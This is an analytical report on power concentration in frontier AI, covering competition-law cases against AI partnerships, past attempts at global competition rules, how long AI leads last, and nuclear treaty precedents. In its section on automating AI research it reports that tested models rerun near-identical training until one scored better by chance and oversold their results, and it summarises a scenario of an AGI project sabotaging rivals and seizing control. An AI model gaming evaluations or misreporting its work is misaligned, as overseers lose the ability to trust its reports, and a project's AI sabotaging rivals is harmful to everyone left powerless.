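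The partners would be in a stronger position if less of the compute were in the United States. If a fifth of it were there, a seizure would set the United States back by about a year and a half on the same estimate, provided it had no large private stock to fall back on. That might give the others time to respond, but the United States would have to accept the restriction while it was still strong enough to refuse. Forethought puts half of the compute there partly because it doubts that the United States would join otherwise.

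## The case for relying on competition law

A treaty to limit or share frontier AI can achieve little until the United States agrees, but competition authorities can act without waiting for that agreement. They can order a company to change a contract, open a service to rivals or abandon a merger, and can fine it for refusing. A foreign company also has to obey if it wants to keep its customers in the authority's country.

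### Orders that bind foreign companies

In January 2026 Brazil's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend new terms for businesses that use WhatsApp, because it was concerned that the terms would shut out rival AI assistants and favour Meta's own. Italy and Türkiye issued similar orders. In June the European Commission told Meta to restore free access for rival assistants because it found that Meta's fees amounted to a ban. Vaithyanathan (2026) describes all four cases in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*. Brazil and Türkiye have no leading AI company and would have little influence under most of the proposed AI treaties, but both could give orders to one of the largest American technology companies.

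Authorities can also stop a merger without a formal agreement between their governments. In 2022 Nvidia gave up its $40 billion purchase of Arm, which licenses its processor designs to much of the chip industry. The FTC had sued to block the deal, and the British and European authorities had opened in-depth investigations. The purchase would have given the leading designer of AI chips control over technology its rivals needed. Arm is still independent of Nvidia, though Bologa relays a report that the FTC is now investigating whether Arm uses its processor designs to gain an unfair advantage in data-centre chips.

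Competition authorities can see documents that treaty inspectors probably never would. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, cites internal strategy papers and messages between executives. Investigations can also survive a change of government. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that the US Department of Justice began its broad investigation of Nvidia under President Biden and has continued it under President Trump.

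### Remedies and the problems they target

Cloud companies that develop their own models can learn much about a rival lab's plans from its bills and its use of their machines. Vaithyanathan lists proposals to bar cloud providers from developing general-purpose models, and chip designers from investing in AI developers. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, also want authorities to consider such separation more often. Separation would remove the supplier's motive to favour its own model, so regulators would not have to check every price. But a Google lab cut off from Google's profits and data centres would have to find money and chips elsewhere, and training would cost as much as before.

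Interoperability rules are meant to reduce lock-in. A company that has built its software around one cloud provider can find it expensive to leave, and may use that provider's AI models because they are the easiest to add. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) proposes to make Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, although they fall below its usual numerical thresholds. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* reports that the two together have 55% of the European cloud market and that a final decision is expected within weeks. According to Foo's *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*, the two companies would face limits on favouring their own services. They would also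 have to let customers move their data and connect to rival services. A lab or hospital could then switch provider more cheaply, though it would mostly be choosing among the same few companies.

Rules on fair access to chips would address favouritism during a shortage. According to Mint, American investigators have explored whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and its processors from Groq, a start-up whose technology Nvidia licensed in 2025. If the rules banned such conditions, a start-up could buy networking equipment elsewhere without losing its place in the queue for chips. A similar rule for cloud companies would stop them from serving their own labs first.

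Limits on exclusive contracts would help labs that depend on one investor. For years, Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power and the only outside company with a licence to most of its technology. If authorities had banned the exclusive terms, OpenAI could have bought computing power from Google or Oracle sooner, and Microsoft's rivals might have gained earlier access to OpenAI's models. But an investor may offer less money if it can't keep competitors out.

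Authorities could also strike out contract terms that protect the leaders' models from imitation. Stucke and Ezrachi found that OpenAI, Google and Meta all restricted customers from using their models to develop competing ones. Without those terms, a follower could legally train its own model on a leader's answers and catch up more cheaply. The leader would earn less from training a better model, so this remedy would narrow the gap partly by weakening the leader's incentive to improve.

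When a purchase threatens to close off competitors' route to customers, a competition authority can approve it with conditions. Bologa reports that ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, because the deal could replace Europe's dependence on other companies' models with dependence on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to other chipmakers, and a merger condition would make that promise enforceable.

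### Why partnerships escape merger review

So far, merger control has done little to restrain the largest AI partnerships. Vaithyanathan's August 2026 review covers eight transactions between AI labs and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions had examined since late 2023. Nearly all fell outside merger law. The table gives the outcomes of the main cases.

| Deal | Authority | Outcome |
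|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | United Kingdom | Strong influence, but no new control |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Germany | Influence, but too little German business when it arose |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Union | Reportedly not a takeover |
| Microsoft and Mistral | United Kingdom, Brazil | Outside merger law |
| Amazon and Anthropic | United Kingdom | Outside merger law |
| Google and Character.AI | Brazil | Outside merger law |
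| Microsoft and Inflection | United Kingdom | Reviewed as a merger and cleared |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Germany | Possibly a merger, but too little German business |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Brazil | Review ordered despite low revenue |

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows how a minority investor with a cloud contract can avoid review. Under British law, the CMA must establish three things before it can send a merger for in-depth investigation:

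- One company has gained control over another, or a higher level of control than it had. The lowest level is "material influence" over the other company's commercial policy. Above it are de facto control, which means being able to decide that policy, and full legal control.
- The target has enough turnover in the UK, or the two companies together supply more than 25% of some product or service there.
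- No more than four months have passed since the deal took place or its main facts came out, whichever is later.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and the CMA believes this gave Microsoft material influence over the company. That level of control would have been enough for a review. But OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain, so the CMA saw no reason to investigate, and it later ran out of time. In January 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because Microsoft probably already had material influence and the new contracts did not seem to have changed that.

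In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any employee who wanted to follow, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. The CMA opened an investigation the next month, but it could only ask whether Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI had become de facto control. The evidence was mixed. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion and had great power over OpenAI's computing supply. In early 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of Altman's dismissal less than an hour before the public announcement. OpenAI had also found new investors and made a deal with Apple.

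In January 2025, during the investigation, Microsoft loosened its exclusive computing contract. OpenAI could get much of its new capacity from other suppliers, as long as it gave Microsoft the first chance to provide it. Partly for this reason, the CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it, and that the CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership. After 15 months, the CMA had not ruled on whether the partnership harmed competition, and it stressed that its decision did not mean there were no concerns.

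An investor could exploit this by buying influence over a young lab that has no British sales, waiting four months, and then investing ten times as much without a review, provided that it never took control. Other companies could learn from Microsoft's example even if Microsoft did not plan it that way.

TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suggested the British government's push for economic growth had influenced the decision. The CMA's reasoning doesn't depend on that explanation. But the CMA admits there is no clear line between strong influence and control, so a tougher authority might have decided the other way.

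A threshold lower than control would not have been enough by itself. German merger law already covers influence short of control, and the Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* concludes that Microsoft had such influence by 2021 at the latest. But the authority could not act, because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany until 2023 and the relationship had not deepened in a legally relevant way since then. The European Commission, which requires control, never opened a formal investigation. Stolton (2024), in *Microsoft’s $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover*, cites unnamed sources for the Commission's reasons.

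Authorities have had more success with deals in which a company hires a rival's staff. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) accepts that Microsoft's hiring of almost everyone at Inflection could count as a merger, although Inflection's German business was also too small for a review. The CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) records that Britain cleared the deal within two months of opening its inquiry. Brazil used a discretionary power to order a review of the same deal, which fell below the usual revenue threshold.

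A legislature could combine Germany's test of influence with Brazil's discretion over small deals, and give authorities longer to act. That would probably have brought the OpenAI partnership under review, but it would also bring in many ordinary investments. Vaithyanathan accepts that authorities would need new ways to distinguish these from deals like the OpenAI partnership.

### Whether to intervene early

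Some scholars think these partnerships should escape review. *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) compares early intervention to the film in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Barnett, an American law professor, sees Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a sensible division of labour in which OpenAI provided the researchers and Microsoft provided the money and data centres. Ordinary investors might have found the project too expensive and risky, so OpenAI might never have challenged Google, whose researchers had invented much of the underlying technology, without Microsoft's support. By December 2025, ChatGPT had 75% of the American chatbot market, while Google's Gemini had almost 6%.

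Barnett also doubts that a dominant company usually gains by extending its power into a neighbouring market. Suppose a business will pay $100 a month for cloud computing and an AI assistant together, and rival assistants cost $30. A company with a monopoly on cloud computing can already charge $70 for it. If it forces customers to take its own assistant for $40, they will pay only $60 for cloud computing, so the total stays at $100. On this view, a company probably bundles the two products because they work better or cost less together.

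Barnett accepts an important exception. Bundling can be profitable if it drives out a rival that might later have threatened the monopoly itself. In the 1990s Microsoft gave away its browser with Windows, and the US government argued that it did so partly because Netscape's browser could have made Windows less important. A cloud company might similarly use its position to weaken an independent lab before the lab could build its own data centres. Barnett sees little sign of this in OpenAI's case, since OpenAI has sold its technology to Apple and bought computing from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

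Later events partly support Barnett. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its remaining right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, though no authority had ordered it to. But Microsoft also disclosed a stake of about 27%, and the CMA had found that it used its position to steer OpenAI towards Microsoft's commercial aims. Barnett mainly compares the partnership with a world in which OpenAI lacked the money to compete. An authority could instead have allowed the investment and struck out the exclusive terms. Anthropic has raised money from both Amazon and Google, which suggests that a frontier lab can find large investors without tying itself to one. However, Anthropic did so later than OpenAI, when investors had better reason to expect a profit.

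Stucke and Ezrachi, writing before Barnett, argue that authorities will find it much easier to keep AI markets open than to reopen them later. They report that many competition officials privately admit they missed the forces that let Google, Meta and other companies dominate the internet. Court cases then took years and mostly failed to restore competition. Companies can also start out open and close later. Google encouraged phone makers and app developers to adopt Android, then imposed much stricter terms once most of the world's phones ran on it. OpenAI's willingness to work with Microsoft's competitors today is therefore weak evidence of what a dominant OpenAI would do.

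The size of past penalties supports their argument. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* lists all three fines the EU has imposed under the Digital Markets Act: €500 million for Apple, €200 million for Meta and €890 million for Google. Together they total less than 1% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on capital projects between July and September 2026. A company could treat fines of that size as a cost of doing business, so authorities would have to rely on orders that change its conduct.

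No single company has come to dominate the market for models since Stucke and Ezrachi wrote, but ownership of compute has become more concentrated. The case for early action is therefore stronger for cloud computing and chips than for models. It is also stronger for remedies that authorities can reverse. If a ban on exclusive contracts discourages investment, an authority can lift it the following year, but it would struggle to reverse a mistaken break-up of Google. In early 2024, the US FTC ordered five companies to provide information about their AI investments and partnerships, and it published a staff report a year later (FTC, 2025). Such studies cost little and would help authorities choose a remedy, but they do not change any contracts.

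More competition could also make AI less safe. Stucke and Ezrachi warn that rivals may release models too early and that governments may refuse to regulate for fear of falling behind. A competition authority that created three more frontier developers would reduce centralisation but might intensify the race. Whether it should then let those developers cooperate on safety is a separate question of cartel law.

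### What competition law leaves alone

Competition law tolerates a monopoly won with a better product, so even well-funded authorities with perfect timing could not prevent the outcome that worries people most. Suppose a lab used its own AI to improve its next model, got two years ahead and attracted every customer. An authority could stop the lab from abusing that position later, but by then the lab might be powerful enough to resist.

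National authorities also protect their own markets first. Since 1918 American law has allowed exporters to form certain cartels that would otherwise be illegal, as long as they do not harm competition within the United States. An authority in Kenya could prohibit such a cartel from operating there, but it would have trouble collecting evidence in California, and a company facing a large fine might prefer to leave a small market. The European Union has more bargaining power because few companies can afford to leave it, but The Business Times reports that its Digital Markets Act has angered President Trump and complicated trade talks.

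Governments can set merger rules aside when they want a national champion. The British statute under which the CMA examined OpenAI also lets ministers approve mergers on certain public-interest grounds, and they can add new grounds with Parliament's approval. In 2008 they added financial stability so that Lloyds TSB could take over HBOS, a failing bank, although the competition authority had found that the merger could harm customers. A government that feared losing an AI race could add another ground to let two labs merge. The EU's new merger guidelines, which Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes as the first overhaul in 20 years, could also make such mergers easier to approve, even without an emergency.

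### Putting competition rules in a treaty

Stucke and Ezrachi believe that no jurisdiction can regulate AI markets alone and that authorities will have to cooperate worldwide. A treaty could help by setting common rules for mergers and stopping governments from exempting their national champions. Governments have tried to agree on global competition rules several times since the Second World War, with little success.

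The most ambitious attempt was the Havana Charter of 1948, which would have created an International Trade Organization. Its members would have promised to act against harmful business practices that affected international trade, including price-fixing, dividing up markets and agreements to hold back new technology. A country could have complained to the organisation, which would have investigated and recommended remedies, but only national governments could have enforced them. More than 50 countries signed the charter. In the US Congress, some opponents thought it interfered too much with American policy, and others thought it allowed too many exceptions to free trade. The Truman administration stopped seeking approval in 1950, and without the United States the organisation never came into being. Competition rules were only one part of a broad charter, so its failure is weak evidence that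 they would have failed alone. But the United States also rejected a separate agreement on competition rules, which a United Nations committee drafted in 1953.

Developing countries tried again in the 1970s to get binding rules for multinational companies. Richer countries, where most of those companies were based, would accept only recommendations. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting principles in 1980. They advise governments to control cartels and abuses of dominance, and to take account of poorer countries' needs. An expert group discusses how governments apply them, but it may not judge particular governments or companies. The principles have had some influence as a model for national laws, and more than 130 countries and territories now have competition laws of some kind. But the principles themselves would give Kenya no way to challenge a merger between two American AI labs.

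The World Trade Organization (WTO) seemed a more promising forum because its members can authorise trade penalties against a country that breaks the rules. It set up a working group on competition in 1996, mainly at the European Union's urging. The EU proposed a modest agreement with basic principles of fairness, a ban on the worst cartels and voluntary cooperation between authorities. Many developing countries feared it would force them to open their markets to foreign companies and give up policies that helped local ones. Some had no competition authority and doubted they could afford one. The United States preferred informal cooperation and did not want trade judges to second-guess its antitrust decisions. Talks in Cancún collapsed in 2003 over this and other disputes, and the WTO dropped competition from its negotiations the following year.

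These attempts failed largely because the countries with the strongest companies had little to gain from foreign oversight, and poorer countries suspected that the rules would suit richer ones. Both problems would arise again with AI. The United States would have to give other governments a say over its most valuable companies, and a country like Brazil might have to stop favouring its own start-ups before any of them could compete.

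The European Union is the main exception. Its members gave the Commission power to investigate and fine companies directly, and they accepted limits on subsidies to their own industries, which ordinary competition law does not restrict. They did so as part of a common market that gave each member access to the others' customers. A group of middle powers could make a smaller bargain by agreeing to review large AI deals according to their worldwide value, even if the lab had no local sales, and to investigate them together. Microsoft might have ignored an objection from Canada alone in 2019, but it could hardly have given up its business in Canada, Japan, Brazil and the European Union to keep one exclusive contract with a small lab.

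## How long a lead in frontier AI lasts

Competition cases can take years and treaties often take longer, so both remedies depend on how long the leading AI developer stays ahead. If rivals catch up within months, no company can dominate for long, and a treaty to prevent domination may be unnecessary. If a lead can grow too large to close, governments would have to agree on a treaty beforehand, because whoever held the lead would have no reason to sign one afterwards and nobody could force them to.

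### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. Railways are the usual example, because a second line between the same towns costs about as much as the first and brings few new passengers. Frontier AI looks similar, since a model is expensive to train and cheap to use. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a Minnesota Law Review essay by Goldstein and Salib (2026), gives three arguments that this resemblance is misleading.

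Their main reason is that followers can match an advance cheaply. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that training costs halve every eight months, close to the two-thirds annual fall that Scher and colleagues assume. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. Followers also benefit from diminishing returns, because doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If it takes 1,000 times as much, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would get about 79% of the leader's performance.

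OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a better one, V3, for just over $5 million. That figure leaves out the research DeepSeek needed to train V3 so cheaply, but Goldstein and Salib point out that anyone can now repeat the training run without repeating the research. A leader can therefore charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no free model can do, and the free models keep improving.

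They also think user data has lost most of its importance. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Progress depends on how many good problems and virtual environments a company's engineers can build, and having hundreds of millions of users helps little with that. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, grew from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026.

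This change does not help every follower. Qian reports that China's industry for post-training data is at a very early stage compared with America's. Reinforcement learning also takes a great deal of compute, which the leaders already have.

Goldstein and Salib's third reason is that some market power may be useful. They draw on work for which the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel Prize. It found that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to need new products but can still profit from them. A lab with a six-month lead can earn back some of its investment before followers catch up and it has to innovate again. Goldstein and Salib suggest that doing nothing for now might be the best response even to a natural monopoly in AI.

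This is a good argument that AI will stay cheap, but a weaker one that power will stay dispersed. Goldstein and Salib sketch one possible 2045 in which competition holds profit margins at around 1%, yet four companies have automated about 6% of the world economy and each takes in $10 trillion a year. They still describe these companies as "immensely powerful". They also leave out chips and cloud computing, which they consider more concentrated than the market for models.

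### How far behind the followers are

Developers stay in the OECD's leading group for only a few months, which supports the view that leads fade. However, a developer can join the group with a modestly capable model if the model is cheap enough, so the eight developers in the group may differ widely in ability.

Rankings of AI models' ability also change quickly. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on this index in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, fell from third in the world in July to ninth by September.

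*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time, and finds the day when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

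Part of that lag is the wait for the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. At launch, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. These figures show no clear trend since 2024, so followers have kept pace without catching up. They measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, which may be a poor guide to how long the follower will take to reach the leader's.

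How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the skill measured. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate that they were 4.4 months behind in September 2026, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's own estimate was about four months. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills and finds that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

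Mozilla also found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months.

Gaps in test scores are harder to interpret than gaps in months. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on a set of tests called LiveBench and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. On the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro has 47 points and Fable 5.2 has 65, a gap of 28%. The comparisons involve different models and dates, but the choice of test probably matters too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging all models by one fixed set of tests, because each test belongs to a particular era. Once most models do well on an old test,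 their scores bunch together even if one is far better at newer tasks.

The lag also depends on what the leaders and their governments allow. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The Korea Times reports that in September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. Several leading Chinese labs dispute that their progress comes from distillation.

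Since then Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and the US government has tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has fewer chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that China's lag could grow to nine months as a result. If followers catch up partly by copying, a leader could lengthen its lead by refusing to sell its best model.

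### How a lead could become permanent

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) describe how the first project to build AGI could come to rule the world. The project would have to decide whom its AI obeys, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If the AI then improved itself into superintelligence very quickly, the project would have an enormous advantage over everyone else. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build its own army and disarm other military powers without bloodshed. It could also use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop others from developing superintelligence.

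Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on followers remaining free to buy chips, study the leader's methods and train their own models. A project with this much power could take that freedom away.

The chance that a leading AI project becomes a world government depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. MacAskill and Hadshar call this scenario speculative, and they also list one in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. They think a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its own government could watch it and take it over. Other countries could threaten war, or withhold chipmaking components, to get a copy of the model. A company's lead might therefore turn into the lead of the United States or China, which would still leave other countries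 behind.

A lead can become overwhelming even if the lag in months never grows. Suppose a follower is always seven months behind. If some measure of ability doubles every seven months, the leader scores twice as high. If the measure doubles every month, the leader is seven doublings ahead and scores 2⁷, or 128, times as high. The table shows this ratio for other lags and rates of progress.

| Ability doubles every | 3-month lag | 7-month lag | 9-month lag |
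|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 3.5 months | 1.8 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 1 month | 8 | 128 | 512 |

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete about half the time. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reports that this figure rose from around 30 seconds in 2022 to around 12 hours in 2026. That is about ten and a half doublings, or one every four to five months. At that pace, when the leader can do 12-hour tasks, a follower seven months behind can do tasks of about four hours. If the figure doubled every month instead, the follower could do only tasks of less than six minutes.

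Even a 128-fold lead would not be permanent by itself, because the follower would reach the leader's present level in seven months. To make the lead last, the leader would have to use it within that time to block the follower or take control of something the follower needed. Seven months could be ample time to sabotage a rival's data centres, though it is short for building factories and an army.

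Diminishing returns would also slow the leader. AI researchers could keep up monthly doublings only if they got better at finding improvements fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding them. Nobody knows whether they could, and this is probably the most important disagreement between people who expect leads to fade and people who fear a permanent one.

### Whether AI can automate AI research yet

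*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent better training methods by itself. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. Each model had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen that paper.

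On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, though it seems to have borrowed from existing methods. It also made training much slower. After the testers adjusted for this and excluded improvements due to chance, the figure was 15%. Fable 5 achieved about 2%, effectively no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both oversold their methods in their reports. A human would have to check all such research carefully, which would use up much of the time saved.

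Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing the human technique, but it did not match the original. This suggests that the models have trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out.

The test covered only one technique, and a lab could give its own AI far more compute and guidance from experienced people. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. But other tests had similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents tried to answer the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks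 from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

AI can speed up research long before it replaces researchers. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a training program run faster with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The study used only one task, and better assistance does not make a long experiment finish sooner. Even so, a lab that kept its newest model to itself would have a similar advantage over every competitor.

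The labs report rapid progress but not full automation. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol post-train a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. In June, Anthropic said that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help, but that this might come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. It also said that humans made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of work. According to *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* in Faster, Please!, Anthropic's engineers now ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, sees a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

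Google's more recent statement is more cautious. FutureSearch (2026) reports that the document accompanying Google's Gemini 4 Argon model lists two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for accelerating it, and that the model has reached neither. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30% chance that Google will report crossing a threshold by late 2027. Labs have an incentive to overstate their progress, since talk of self-improving AI attracts investors, and to understate it, since crossing a threshold can bring stricter safety requirements.

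### How to tell which view is right

If leads fade, followers should stay within a few months of the frontier, abilities should keep doubling at about the present rate, and the leading lab should keep changing. If automated research can make a lead permanent, one lab should start to improve faster than the others and stay ahead through several rounds of releases. Repeating Epoch AI's test with new papers might give an earlier warning, because a model that regularly matched human inventions it had never seen would be much closer to running a lab's research by itself.

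Public rankings can miss the most important evidence, because labs do not release everything they build. Raschka warns that private models may have reached the scores he compares before the public ones did. Buntz (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, that OpenAI was at first offering GPT-5.6 Sol only to "trusted partners". In November, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. That model had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox.

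Suppose a follower appears to be three months behind, but the leader used its model internally for six months before releasing it. The real lag is then nine months. If abilities doubled every seven months, the leader would be 2.4 times as capable as the follower instead of 1.3 times, which might not matter much. If they doubled every month, it would be 512 times as capable instead of 8 times.

A lab may withhold a model because it is worried about hackers or lacks the chips to serve millions of customers, not because it wants to dominate anyone. It would be more worrying if a lab had a much better model, could sell it safely and at a high price, and still used it only for its own research. That lab would be giving up revenue to move further ahead, which makes sense mainly if it expects the lead to be worth more than the sales.

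Outsiders cannot easily see this happening, so governments would have to require labs to report how capable their internal models are and how much of their research those models do. The American and Chinese governments could each do this without a treaty, though other countries would learn the results only if those two shared them. The reports would also have to be frequent, because with monthly doubling, a lab that reported every three months could become eight times as capable between reports. A government that waited for clear proof of a runaway lead would probably start treaty talks too late.

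## Whether earlier treaties spread or locked in control of advanced technology

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to put the technology under international ownership. No other country leading in a technology has come so close to what supporters of a shared AI project want, but the offer failed within the year. Four agreements, on nuclear weapons, seabed mining, battleships and ozone-damaging chemicals, had different outcomes.

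### The Baruch Plan

The idea came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, named after the two American officials in charge. They and their advisers, including Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors alone could stop a country from diverting uranium from power stations to bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no great advantage and other countries would have time to respond. Forethought's plan to keep half of a joint AI project's compute outside the United States follows similar reasoning.

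Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, toughened it by adding certain punishment for countries that broke the rules. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages and give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed that every country destroy its bombs first and that negotiators work out the controls afterwards.

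Each side had good reason to refuse the other's order of steps. The American plan would have made the Soviet Union let in inspectors and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have made the United States disarm with no way to check whether anyone else was building bombs in secret. In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

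It is hard to know how sincere the offer was. During the talks the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific, and Congress passed a law that stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb. But a more generous offer might have failed too, since in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb.

Countries negotiating an AI treaty would also have to settle who goes first. The United States would want to inspect Chinese data centres before it shared its best models, and China would want the models, or a halt to American training, before it let inspectors in. An AI deal might be easier in one respect, because a lead of a few months is less to give up than a lead of three years. But it would be harder for the US government to hand over frontier models, because it would have to buy or seize them from companies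 such as Anthropic and Google, whereas it already owned the bombs and the factories that made them.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1968 five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep what they had. The bargain is in four of its articles:

- Article I forbids the nuclear powers to give nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help countries without them to make them.
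- Article II forbids everyone else to acquire or make them.
- Article IV lets all members use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and asks those with the technology to share it.
- Article VI obliges all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The first two are firm prohibitions. Article IV lets suppliers largely decide how much to share, and Article VI sets no date.

Nuclear weapons have spread much less than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. Finke counts 190 members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) calls the wider system of nuclear controls "remarkably successful".

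The treaty was only one part of that system, though. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the great powers also gave security guarantees to countries that complied and threatened those that did not. Some scholars think the United States gave non-proliferation as high a priority as rebuilding Europe. West Germany and Japan could do without nuclear weapons partly because American ones protected them. A treaty alone would probably not have reassured them.

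The division between nuclear powers and everyone else has lasted. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a country as a nuclear power only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so India, which first tested one in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. Members without nuclear weapons must accept international inspections, while the five recognised powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. American and Russian arsenals have shrunk greatly since the 1980s, mainly through separate agreements between the two countries. The last of those agreements has expired, and none of the five powers has disarmed. According to Finke, 95 countries have signed a newer treaty that bans nuclear weapons. No country that has nuclear weapons has signed it.

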